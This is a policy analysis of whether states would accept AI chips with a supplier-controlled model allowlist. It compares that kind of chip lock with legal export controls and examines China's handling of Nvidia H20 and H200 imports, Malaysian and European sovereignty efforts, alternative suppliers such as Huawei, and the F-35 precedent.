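| | Limit in law or contract | Limit enforced by the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Officials must find a breach and act on it | The chip refuses at once, or when its permission expires |
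| Room for appeal | Chips already installed can work during the dispute | The model stays blocked during the dispute |
| Emergencies | The owner can break the rule and answer for it later | The owner must wait for a signature |
| Visibility | The rule is normally public, but a breach can stay hidden | A breach is harder, but a refusal can stay private |
| Reversibility | Officials can suspend or repeal the rule | The key holder can lift a refusal quickly, but the lock remains |

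The US can restrict new chip exports quickly. The remote access rule applied to most new shipments from the day it was published, and the April 2025 ban on the H20 stopped sales of an entire product. Legal restrictions take longer to apply inside foreign data centres, where BIS gave existing operators 90 days to obtain a licence. With an allowlist, the same decision could take effect as soon as the chips received a new list.

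Objections to American export rules have sometimes worked. The Biden administration's worldwide rule never came into use after allies and companies protested, and the March 2026 draft disappeared within days of the first press report. The formal procedure gives objectors less chance to stop a rule before it applies. BIS is accepting comments on the remote access rule until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. A designer could also give buyers an appeal against an allowlist decision, with deadlines and independent judges, but a buyer could not run the disputed model until the judges ruled in its favor.

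That matters most in an emergency. Suppose a health ministry needs an unapproved model during an epidemic. If the only obstacle were a licence condition, the ministry could run the model and explain itself afterwards, and American officials could decide not to punish it. BIS has shown such restraint before, when it let data centres keep using chips that its May 2026 guidance had called into question. A chip that checks for a signature would block the model even in an epidemic, so the ministry would have to reach the key holder and persuade it to approve the model in time.

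American officials have good reason to want enforcement built into the hardware, because a smuggler can hide a breach of contract for months. A buyer state benefits from published rules, which its parliament, newspapers and allies can read and criticise. The United States normally keeps individual licence applications confidential, but when it refuses a licence, several companies at least know about the shipment. A key holder could leave one model off the approved list with hardly anyone noticing.

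A key holder that changed its mind could approve a model within minutes, while officials may take months to amend a rule. But the power itself would be harder to remove from chips than from regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended a rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies in November 2025, less than two months after publishing it, and has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The suspension required no changes to any chips, whereas escaping a key wired into the chips, as in Petrie's design, would mean replacing them.

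The US can also withdraw legal freedoms. Under BIS advice from 2009, data centres could rent chips to Chinese companies, and many presumably invested on that basis, but the rule of November 2026 restricted the business. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS made contestable claims in the new rule about whether some earlier arrangements had been legal. A state that prefers legal limits because they are predictable may therefore find them less predictable than it expected.

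A better reason to prefer American rules to an allowlist is that they leave the buyer with the final decision. A government may face heavy penalties for breaking a rule, but it can still choose to break it. The United States must then decide whether punishment is worth a public quarrel and lost sales, which discourages it from interfering over small matters. With an allowlist, the key holder can refuse one model with almost no downside, and the buyer can only break the lock or find other chips.

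This freedom has little practical value for a buyer that always intended to obey. It might even welcome a chip that could prove it was obeying, if the alternative were a licence requirement for the whole country. But a location check or a signed report could provide that proof without giving anyone a veto over models.

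## Did China stop buying, and was security the reason?

Chinese companies kept trying to buy Nvidia's chips after the summons of July 2025, but their government let in very few. Its approvals and refusals fit a policy of protecting Chinese chipmakers better than they fit fear of a backdoor. The two motives overlap, though, because a state that worries about being cut off also wants its own suppliers.

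### From the H20 to the H200

Chinese agencies mostly instructed companies in private, so much of what is known comes from journalists' unnamed sources. The notices of summer 2025 discouraged use of the H20. That September, the Financial Times reported that the CAC, the regulator behind the summons, had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip designed for China.

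Sales of the H20 fell to almost nothing. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that sizeable orders "never materialized" in the quarter to October 2025, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). Kress blamed geopolitics and stronger competition inside China. VectorShift's summary of the call puts H20 sales at about $50 million, or about 4,000 chips at the price of roughly $12,000 each implied by Nvidia's July order.

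In November 2025 Reuters reported the broadest restriction so far. New data centres with any state funding were to use only Chinese AI chips, and projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. No agency has published this guidance.

Washington changed course in December 2025, when President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. Chinese state media's estimate of the H20's computing power implies that the H200 has about five times as much. Beijing's response was confusing. In mid-January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers had been telling agents the H200 was not permitted. Later that month, it reported that the government had conditionally approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

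Every purchase of Nvidia's H200 chips needed separate approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. In mid-July an American trade official told Congress that only a very small quantity had shipped. That same month, Chinese officials reportedly told several companies that they could buy limited numbers for training AI models. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, half the number Reuters had reported in January. Officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference, which means running a finished model for its users.

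ByteDance and Tencent had each received roughly 10,000 H200s by August. By early November, several large internet companies each had about 10,000, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources.

On 17 November Kress, by now interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the quarter to 25 October. That is about 2% of Nvidia's revenue of $115.8 billion for that quarter. Its forecast of $130 billion for the next quarter includes no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China, according to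 secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

The $2.4 billion is very unlikely to include the Hong Kong stockpile. Divided among 600,000 chips, it would be $4,000 each, a third of the price of the much weaker H20. Presumably, most of the stockpiled H200s had not been sold to anyone in China.

### Chinese companies still want the chips

Large Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips, despite official policy. In October 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had more than three million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 cards on order, at about $11,400 each, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The orders were worth more than $35 billion, about ten times the H20 order that preceded the summons. The card is meant for powerful desktop computers, but it was among the best Nvidia products that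 American rules still let the companies buy.

The companies ordered more than they expected to receive. Nvidia had told partners that they might get only 5% to 10% of what they asked for, and buyers who expect rationing often ask for more than they need. But even a tenth of the orders would be worth $3.5 billion, a lot to spend with a supplier that state media had accused of building remote shutdown into its chips.

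Unofficial prices are better evidence, because they come closer to what buyers would pay. By late October 2026 sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States does not let China buy, were on offer for more than 20 million yuan. These were asking prices from a single source, and other server parts may also have become more expensive. But if buyers had widely believed that the chips contained a backdoor, that belief should have pushed prices down.

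Some of this buying was quite open. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment as China Has Yet to Approve* found a university procurement result from 21 October that listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. The university evidently saw no need to hide the purchase, though two cards are no threat to national security.

Smugglers took considerable legal risks to meet the same demand, as the Super Micro indictment suggests, and their customers paid for that risk as well as the chips. Other companies used Nvidia hardware in data centres abroad, as Alibaba reportedly did in Johor, Malaysia. An overseas data centre doesn't protect a Chinese customer from a backdoor. If the chip copied data or stopped working, the customer would lose as much in Malaysia as in Shanghai, and would also be subject to a foreign government's laws.

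Private demand shows that the accusation did not frighten the chips' users, but it is weaker evidence about what officials believed, and it does not prove that the chips are safe. A company weighs the risk to its own business, and an AI developer that falls behind its competitors this year may care little about a shutdown that might come in a war. The government has to consider what would happen if every large company's chips stopped at once.

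### Which government refused what

Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company's share of China's market for AI data-centre chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Huang has blamed American export controls, while Tom's Hardware links the drop to Beijing's blocking of H200 orders. The American and Chinese governments both reduced Nvidia's sales in China, but they did so for different products.

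| Nvidia chip | Washington | Beijing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Blocked it in April 2025, then relented in July | Discouraged companies from using it | About $50 million sold in the quarter to October 2025 |
| H200 | Barred it until December 2025, then licensed about ten buyers | Approved purchases one by one and held back large imports | $2.4 billion sold in the quarter to October 2026, then no more shipments |
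| B300 (Blackwell) | Barred it | Had no legal imports to decide on | Blackwell servers on the unofficial market only |
| RTX PRO 5500 | Allowed it | No reported ban as of October 2026 | More than three million ordered, far beyond Nvidia's planned supply |

The H200 is the clearest case of a Chinese refusal. American licences reportedly allowed each approved company to buy up to 100,000 chips, so about ten companies could have bought a million in total. But only tens of thousands are known to have reached the mainland, even though customers wanted the chips and hundreds of thousands were in warehouses near Shenzhen.

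It was the US that kept the Blackwell chips out of China. Beijing might have restricted them too, but it never had to decide, so their absence is not evidence of Chinese suspicion. Nvidia prefers to talk about the US restrictions, and it blamed "outdated" curbs when the RTX orders became public (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*). It has an obvious reason to do so, since it can lobby Congress far more easily than China's planning agency.

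It is harder to say who was responsible for the halt of November 2026, and it would be wrong to count it as a Chinese security decision. Kress gave no reason. Beijing was withholding import approval at the time, and Washington had just issued its rule on remote access to chips. Huang had resigned the week before, and on the day of the announcement Nvidia set up a board committee to oversee national security and export controls. Tao and Chi (2026), in *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*, report that Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, thought the committee might lead to "self-imposed restrictions". Nvidia may have decided that a trade worth 2% of its revenue was no longer worth the trouble with both governments.

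### Fear of a backdoor

If Chinese officials mainly feared tracking and remote shutdown, we would expect them to keep Nvidia's chips out of sensitive places, however fast the chips were. The guidance on state-funded data centres fits this well. The preference for Chinese chips in inference fits at least the fear of shutdown, because a company loses weeks of work if its training chips stop, but its customers lose the service immediately if its inference chips stop.

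If officials feared that the chips were copying data, they would be more likely to keep them out of training than to reserve them for it, because training uses a company's most valuable data and produces the model weights.

The approval of the H200 is the biggest problem for this explanation. The H20 and H200 belong to the same generation, come from the same company and depend on the same kind of signed firmware and closed drivers. Beijing conditionally approved the H200, the stronger chip, within six months of calling the H20 a security risk, and it announced no test that had cleared the H200.

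Security could be a reason to treat the H200 differently from the H20. Yuyuan Tantian's point that disabling the H20 would hurt almost nobody outside China does not apply to the H200, which also sells in other countries, so a hidden function that stopped all H200s would hit American companies too. But firmware could pick out individual chips by serial number, which weakens this protection. The H200's route to China should also have worried anyone who feared tampering. The United States had the chips brought through its territory to collect a 25% tariff, and Reuters had already reported that American agencies hid trackers in shipments of servers.

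Officials may have believed the alleged backdoor was a real risk and accepted it because they badly needed the chip. If so, they weighed that risk against the chip's performance rather than treating it as a reason to refuse.

### Protection of Chinese chipmakers

A government that wanted to build up the Chinese AI chip designers Huawei and Cambricon would restrict Nvidia's chips where local ones were good enough and let some in where they were not. Beijing did something close to this. Nvidia's H200 can do things that Chinese chips cannot yet match, especially in training, and officials reportedly agreed to allow it for training. They kept inference, where local chips are more competitive, for domestic suppliers.

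According to now財經's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*, which summarises a Financial Times report, regulators told companies that they could send their remaining H200s to Hong Kong and use them there, and Beijing wanted the chips kept outside the mainland to support domestic chipmakers. This also suggests that security was not the main reason, since a chip in Hong Kong could still be used to spy on ByteDance but would not take up mainland data centre space that might otherwise go to Huawei chips. In practice, Hong Kong had too few data centres and too little electricity to run many H200s.

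Protecting domestic chipmakers left China short of AI chips because its factories could not meet the demand. In June 2025 an American export-control official told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, though the United States had an interest in a low estimate. Domestic supply has grown since then. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, said that Chinese chips had cornered the Chinese market by August 2026. They may well account for most legal sales, but buyers would not have bid the price of an H200 server up threefold if they had enough good Chinese chips.

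This explanation accounts for more of the record than fear of a backdoor does, including the quotas and the timing of exceptions. It also accounts for the security language, since suspicion of the faster foreign chip makes it easier for an official to get private companies to buy a slower Chinese one.

Still, protecting domestic chipmakers is partly a security policy. After the H20 ban of April 2025, Beijing could reasonably fear another export ban even if it didn't believe Nvidia's chips contained hidden circuits. Inspecting the chips would not reduce that risk, but building a domestic industry would.

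### Bargaining with Washington

Chinese officials may also have used Nvidia's access to their market as a bargaining chip. If so, restrictions should tighten before negotiations and ease after American concessions. Some of the timing fits, since the summons came during trade talks and the American decision to release the H200 followed a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping.

Later events fit that explanation less well. Washington gave way on a much better chip, yet Beijing still kept most of the chips out for the next eleven months. Beijing could have been holding out for Blackwell, or for something unrelated to chips, but no public document or named official has described such a demand.

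The bargaining explanation is also hard to test, because almost any decision can be read as a negotiating move. Beijing could buy to reward a concession or refuse in order to get a bigger one. Bargaining probably affected when Beijing made its announcements, but it does not explain why officials distinguished so clearly between training and inference, or between the mainland and Hong Kong.

### What China's choices imply for an allowlisted chip

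China discouraged purchases of the H20, an ordinary chip with no known model allowlist, on suspicion of foreign control. If a chip had an allowlist, Chinese officials would not need to allege foreign control, because the sales contract would describe it. Anyone in Beijing who wanted to keep the chip out for commercial reasons would have a much better argument than in 2025.

The demand for H200s also doesn't carry over to a locked version. Chinese companies want these chips largely to train their own models, and training continually changes a model's weights and therefore its hash. The key holder would have to approve the training process without relying on a fixed hash, then approve the finished model before the company could use it. ByteDance might pay three times the normal price for a chip on which it can train any model it likes, but it would have little reason to do so if an American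 official could reject the result.

Beijing has also shown that it wants to make such decisions itself. It was already steering companies towards using H200s for training and Chinese chips for inference, so it is unlikely to give Washington a stronger form of that control.

Most buyers are in a very different position from China. The United States treats China as its main rival and wrote its chip controls largely with China in mind, so Chinese officials have more reason than most to expect that Washington would use any control it had. China also has its own chipmakers, Huawei and Cambricon, and a market that Huang valued at about $50 billion a year, which gives it some leverage when it refuses. If a country without a chip industry refuses Nvidia's terms, it may get a worse chip from abroad or none at all.

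China is therefore likely to be among the most resistant states, but it still admitted tens of thousands of chips that its own state media had cast doubt on, because its companies needed them. A state that needs the chips as badly and has no domestic chipmaker like Huawei would find it harder to refuse chips with a suspected control. China's case doesn't show whether such a state would also accept an open veto over its models, because Chinese companies could run any model they liked on every H200 that got through.

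## Would other countries turn to other suppliers?

Most states that dislike American control over their accelerators lack a chip industry like China's, so they have to find another foreign supplier. That supplier will also be under a government's authority. Malaysia and the European Union have looked for ways to depend less on American technology, but as of September 2026, no foreign government was known to have officially chosen Chinese accelerators over American ones.

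### Who predicts lost customers

Many predictions that American control will drive customers away come from the companies that would lose them. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), an American trade association, argues that compulsory tracking would push friendly countries towards other suppliers. Chinese companies would advertise their chips as "tracking-free", and buyers would have to choose between faster American chips and Chinese ones they might consider more private.

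Shortly before the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the Chip Security Act in March 2026, Flynn objected especially to the phrase "workload verification". Flynn thought even a hint that companies might have to tell Washington what their customers' chips were doing would alarm foreign governments. Huizenga's June text dropped the phrase, so this warning applies less to the later bill, though it would apply fully to a chip that checked which models it ran.

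Flynn says ITI's members build and sell AI hardware, models and cloud services. They have good reason to know what worries their customers, and also to exaggerate it. Flynn also says that some countries are replacing American software with open-source programs, that others have banned certain American programs from government use, and that traditional allies are telling American vendors not to bid. The article doesn't name these countries. A ministry can also replace an office program far more easily than an AI chip. The article appeared on an Indian technology site but doesn't quote any Indian officials or other buyers.

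Many countries have data sovereignty laws, which restrict where companies may store and process data and who may access it. TechNet also argues that if a government thought remote checks on chips conflicted with these laws, it might demand locally controlled equipment or restrict American products.

TechNet cites no particular law, and a timed location check would probably break few laws, since the chip's reply contains a signature and no customer data. A chip that reported which model a tax office was running would be harder to defend, and an allowlist could be harder still. If a health ministry fine-tuned a model on its patients' records, the key holder might want to test the new version before approving it, and the weights could reveal traces of those records.

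CSIS, a think tank, has no member companies that sell chips, but it expects a similar result. It thinks firms in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could gain customers because their products would raise fewer political concerns, even if they were no better technically. CSIS estimates that location checks would cost less than $1 million for a firmware update, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for servers around the world. Those costs are trivial for Nvidia, so the damage CSIS predicts is almost entirely a loss of trust.

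CSIS cites China's reaction to the H20 as an early example of such damage. China was reacting to a suspected hidden function, so the case is poor evidence that an openly declared location check would drive away Malaysia or Germany.

### Why tracking could bring buyers more chips

Supporters of the Chip Security Act predict the opposite. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, American officials must now either restrict exports broadly, which increases demand for Chinese chips, or approve more exports, which helps smugglers. If officials could verify where chips were, they could approve more sales with less risk, and honest buyers would get more chips.

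*How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*, Kit Conklin's personal view for the Atlantic Council, calls this "trusted trade". One American export-control officer covers all of Southeast Asia, and inspectors have historically checked less than 1% of goods for misuse. With so little information, officials can hardly tell a genuine data centre from a smuggler's front company.

This side has commercial interests too. Conklin works for Exiger, a supply-chain risk company, and wants officials to monitor data centres' owners and cloud customers as well as where the chips are. In June 2026 three companies that develop tracking technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, told congressional leaders that better verification would speed up export approvals and lead to larger contracts. They acknowledged that they would profit, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of an NBC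 News report.

Malaysia is an example of how an honest buyer might benefit from records of where its chips are. Conklin claims that half the GPUs shipped there in May 2025 ended up in China. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November 2026 that the country had not yet received evidence that tenants of its data centres had re-exported chips, AsiaOne reported. Location records could settle much of this disagreement. If they showed that the chips were still in Johor, Malaysia would have a strong argument for easier licensing.

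But a buyer would gain only if Washington then approved more exports, and that has not happened in the first large test. Nvidia made its location software compulsory for foreign neoclouds two weeks after American officials had tightened licensing for Malaysia and four other countries. Tracking has so far added to the restrictions instead of replacing them. It may be too early to expect a reward, but a cautious buyer would want a written promise of easier access.

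The two sides disagree less about stronger controls. Conklin writes that industry resisted earlier proposals for kill switches and geofencing, partly because they might affect international sales. The Action Fund accepts that broad American restrictions make Chinese chips more attractive. Their case for location checks therefore lends little support to a model allowlist, under which a state might receive more chips but be unable to run the models it bought them for.

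### What Malaysia accepts, and what it wants for itself

Malaysia's government has mostly accepted American conditions. It imposed export controls on American AI chips in 2025, after pressure from Washington. On 12 November 2026, Johari said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres, including their use of high-performance chips. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that applicants would have to disclose who would operate a data centre, where it would be and how many GPUs it would bring in.

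After the United States announced its remote access rule a few days later, Johari said the new restrictions would give investors "clear direction". The ministry would pass the requirements to all 117 approved data centre projects and ask American officials to clarify the rules on licensing and services to third parties. None of these remarks was a complaint about sovereignty. Malaysia seemed willing to collect much of the information that an American location register would contain, though under its own law.

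The government also quickly changed its position on one company. On 12 November Johari said there were no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, the local unit of Megaspeed, because the minister could see no law to use against a company that bought GPUs for its own data centres. A week later, Reuters reported that Malaysia was investigating Megaspeed's local unit. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

For its own sensitive data, however, Malaysia has considered a Chinese supplier. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the government was leaning towards Huawei's AI chips for a national project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million), in an article republished by Deccan Chronicle as *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). State-linked Telekom Malaysia manages the project, which should keep sensitive government information inside the country, according to Telecompaper's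 *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. Choosing the chip, Huawei's Ascend 910C, would make Malaysia the first foreign government known to have preferred Chinese AI chips to American ones.

Bloomberg relied on unnamed people, and neither the prime minister's office nor the digital ministry answered its questions. *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026), a fuller republication in Ukrainian, reports that one of those people said the government saw the choice as purely commercial. If so, price or delivery dates may matter more than fear of American control. *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) reports that the government had not announced a supplier by 8 September. No decision has become public since.

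The project is small compared with Malaysia's data centre boom. Malaysia could use Huawei chips for the government's own data while its commercial data centres kept buying from Nvidia, as long as the US government did not punish it.

A state that negotiates with Huawei may also get a better American offer. Huawei has been competing to build an AI data centre for Egypt's government, and Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration responded by working on a rival bid. Negotiations with a Chinese supplier are therefore weak evidence that a state intends to switch.

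The UAE, by contrast, agreed to remove Huawei equipment as part of its deal with Washington. It could have afforded either Huawei's chips or American ones, and chose the American ones, which were better but came with stricter conditions. Those conditions still left it free to choose its own models.

### Europe's plans to depend less on foreigners

European institutions express concern about dependence on foreign suppliers more openly than Malaysia does. In June 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a "Technological Sovereignty Package" to reduce this dependence in chips, AI and cloud computing. Evertiq's *EU proposes Chips Act 2.0 and Cloud and AI Act* (2026) describes the package's two main laws. The cloud proposal responds to calls from the European Parliament and member states' governments, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development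 act* (2026). These official proposals are better evidence of what European governments want than an American lobbyist's account.

The proposals may change less than their titles suggest. The Cloud and AI Development Act would create four levels of assurance for cloud services and set rules for public bodies that buy them. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion, 2026), a critical study, concludes that the Act is more likely to preserve the status quo, partly because it treats dependence on foreign providers as a matter of information security. *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) likewise finds that the plans for sovereign clouds do not fully exclude American companies.

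Rules about who runs a cloud service also do not determine whose chips it uses. If a German ministry moved its work from an American cloud company to a German one, American courts and officials would have less influence over its provider. But if both companies used Nvidia's AI chips, a lock in those chips would affect the ministry just as much as before.

The Biden administration's January 2025 plan for licensing AI chip exports worldwide exempted ten EU members from its quotas but not the other seventeen. In *US swings boldly to block China’s AI progress*, Hmaidi and Chang observed that the quotas were high enough to make little difference in the short run, but that the plan caused bad feeling in many European capitals. They still concluded that buyers would have to accept American rules until China or another country could supply high-end AI chips.

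In 2026, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 for every user a few days after launch, because someone had found a way around its safeguards. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* reports that the suspension provoked a backlash from industry and from middle powers, meaning influential states other than the United States and China. It also made open-weight models more attractive, since anyone can download them and run them on their own machines, and nobody can take them away.

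A model allowlist would remove the protection that open models offer against a foreign shutdown. A state could store an open model's weights in its own building and still be unable to run them on its chips. Governments that turned to open models because they feared such a shutdown would therefore be among the hardest to persuade to buy chips with an allowlist.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners. This requirement, dated 30 November, is too recent to have affected many contracts, and the early reactions came from companies rather than governments.

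Another of Nvidia's conditions drew a sharper reaction. Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, quotes the response, "It will definitely hurt business". This is a complaint about losing Chinese customers. A government that runs its own chips for its own ministries has no such customers, so the complaint is weak evidence of how it would react.

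### What a buyer could switch to

Huawei is the most obvious alternative, but its chips still trail Nvidia's best. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei's next accelerator, the Ascend 960, will go on sale in 2027. Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by linking many of them into large clusters and by developing its own memory.

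Huawei may also have too few chips to export. The Action Fund cites an estimate that China's annual demand for the H20 alone is 1.8 million chips, compared with Huawei's output of 200,000. The output figure is out of date, but Rhodium Group still describes China's AI developers as short of computing power, so exports would leave fewer chips for Chinese companies. This matters less for a small buyer, since an order of 10,000 chips would take 5% of even the old output figure. A country that wanted several hundred thousand would have to compete with Huawei's customers in China.

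Huawei is nevertheless looking for customers abroad. On 30 November 2026, the day Nvidia announced its tracking requirement, Huawei began offering customers outside China a cloud service based on its newer Ascend 950 chips. Huawei says the service can keep a training job running for 40 days and recover from a failure within 10 minutes (TechNode, 2026, *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets*). The company has also considered deploying Ascend chips in Latin America (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

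A rented service would still leave a state under foreign control. Huawei would run the machines and could close a customer's account without any lock in the chip. A state worried about being cut off would be safer buying the chips.

Buying Huawei accelerators could also cause trouble with Washington. In 2025, American officials warned countries not to buy the hardware that Malaysia was considering. CSIS repeats an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC. If an accelerator contained one of those chips, a foreign buyer who knew about the violation could come under General Prohibition 10, the American rule against dealing in illegally traded goods. Washington could also block the buyer's next Nvidia order.

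Even without American pressure, buyers could object to Chinese chips for the same reason, with Beijing as the foreign party. A "tracking-free" accelerator still needs firmware and drivers, and its owner would depend on Huawei to update them. China's government could order Huawei to withhold an update or to hide something in one. Britain's long inspection of Huawei's telephone equipment gave only limited assurance. The backdoors that Yuyuan Tantian described are as possible in an Ascend chip as in an H20.

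Beijing also uses trade as leverage. Rhodium Group says Beijing is ready to respond to new American restrictions by using its control over critical materials and components. A state that moved from Nvidia to Huawei would therefore depend on China instead of the United States. That makes sense if the state is more likely to quarrel with Washington than with Beijing, which may be true of some buyers in Southeast Asia or Africa but hardly of Japan. A large buyer could also use both suppliers so that neither government could stop all its chips, but it would then have to maintain software for two kinds of accelerator.

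Switching to AMD or Intel would not help, because both have to obey the same export laws as Nvidia. CSIS expects European and Israeli suppliers to benefit, but they would first need a competitive accelerator, and CSIS names none. It estimates that designing a leading AI chip costs more than $500 million with one recent manufacturing process and more than $700 million with the next. The budget for Malaysia's entire national project would not cover the cheaper design. Major changes to a chip's design and manufacture typically take two to three years, and an entirely new product could take longer.

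A European designer would then need a factory. According to CSIS, TSMC made more than 90% of the world's advanced chips as of 2023. A chip designed in Paris might well be made in Taiwan and still be subject to American export law. Rhodium Group thinks China is the only country with a credible path to supplying nearly everything itself, and expects middle powers to struggle.

According to the same analysis, Nvidia's chips depend on foreign factories and on specialised equipment and materials from Asia and Europe, some of which have a single supplier. The few countries that provide these could bargain for better terms when they buy finished accelerators. Malaysia and Egypt have much less to bargain with, apart from the threat to buy from Huawei.

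### When switching would pay

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how the quality of the alternatives and the fear of a cut-off fit together. Suppose a chip under foreign control is worth 100 to a state over its working life, and the best alternative is worth 40. If the foreign party cuts the chip off, the state loses 300. The loss is larger than the chip's value because hospitals and ministries have come to rely on it. If the chance of a cut-off is *p*, the foreign chip has an expected value of 100 − 300*p*, and the state should switch when this falls below 40:

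100 − 300*p* < 40, so *p* > 20%

A state that puts the chance at 10% values the foreign chip at 70 and buys it. At 30%, the value falls to 10 and the state chooses the alternative. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Illustrative case | The state switches if it puts the chance of a cut-off above |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 20% |
| The best alternative improves from 40 to 70 | 10% |
| Washington punishes the switch, at a cost of 20 | 27% |
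| The alternative has its own 5% chance of a cut-off, which would also cost 300 | 25% |
| A cut-off stops only new chips and updates, and costs 100 | 60% |
| The foreign chip permanently blocks models worth 30 to the state | 10% |
| The foreign chip permanently blocks models worth more than 60 | It switches even if there is no chance of a cut-off |

The case with a 60% threshold is closest to the accelerators that states buy today. If Washington stopped exports to Malaysia, the chips already there would keep working, so Malaysia can tolerate a fairly high chance of a ban before it switches suppliers. If the chips also required an operating licence or an allowlist, a cut-off could stop the installed chips too. Malaysia would then switch at a 20% chance of a cut-off, even if the chips' speed and Washington's intentions stayed the same.

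A permanent ban on some models is different because it is a certain loss, which no promise of uninterrupted service can make up for. The size of the loss depends on what the state wants to run. Most governments would lose nothing from a ban that covered only models built to help design biological weapons. But if the ban covered every Chinese open-weight model, a country whose companies already use them could lose a great deal, and the alternative chip would become more attractive if it could run them.

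Governments will disagree about the chance of a cut-off, and they may give some losses more weight than the formula does. A defence ministry might refuse a 5% risk that its chips would stop in a war, even if the average result looked good. Events such as the suspension of Fable 5 can also suddenly raise a government's estimate of the chance of a cut-off.

The calculation also explains why a state may buy the foreign chip while investing in a substitute. If the state puts the chance of a cut-off at 15%, the foreign chip is worth 55, more than an alternative worth 40. If a few years of investment raise the alternative's value to 70, the state should switch. China has been doing something similar by admitting some H200s for training while reserving other work for domestic chips.

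A substitute can be worth having even if it never replaces the foreign chip. If local or Chinese accelerators could keep the most important services running in an emergency, the loss from a cut-off might be 150 instead of 300. With the same 15% risk, the foreign chip's expected value would rise from 55 to 77.5, so the state could spend up to 22.5 on the backup without being worse off. It would also keep buying the foreign chip until it put the risk above 40%. European chip subsidies or a Malaysian order from Huawei could therefore make those buyers more comfortable with American accelerators, at least as long as the substitutes remain inferior.

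## Have states bought other equipment whose use a supplier can restrict?

States have often bought important equipment from suppliers that kept some control over it. Twenty countries have joined the programme for an American fighter jet that depends on American software, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) gave up two nuclear technologies to get American cooperation. Europe, by contrast, built its own satellite navigation system. In 2026 the Pentagon rejected an American AI model because its maker would not allow every lawful use. None of these suppliers could make the equipment block each new task until they approved it, as the holder of a model allowlist could.

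### The F-35 and its missing kill switch

The F-35 is a stealth fighter made by the American company Lockheed Martin. Its foreign operators depend on the United States for software, spare parts and mission data files, libraries of radar and other signals that help the aircraft recognise threats. American facilities update these files, so the United States could weaken a foreign fleet by delaying an update, as Armed Forces Press (2025) points out. The aircraft would still fly, but its pilot would know less about new air defences.

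Operators have sometimes bargained over this dependence. In 2019 two partner countries threatened to leave the F-35 programme but stayed (Insinna, 2019, *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here's why they didn't*). At the time, foreign operators could not stop the aircraft's logistics system from sending sensitive data to the United States. Israel negotiated the right to add its own electronic warfare equipment and software.

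In March 2025, after the United States abruptly cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, newspapers in Belgium, Switzerland, Germany and Britain asked whether Washington could disable their countries' F-35s (TWZ, *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*). Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, said there was no indication that it could. The Swiss defence ministry said that nobody could block the aircraft by interfering with its electronics, and that Switzerland needed no one's consent to use its weapons in its own defence. On 18 March the Pentagon's F-35 office said, "There is no kill switch" (quoted in Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch*).

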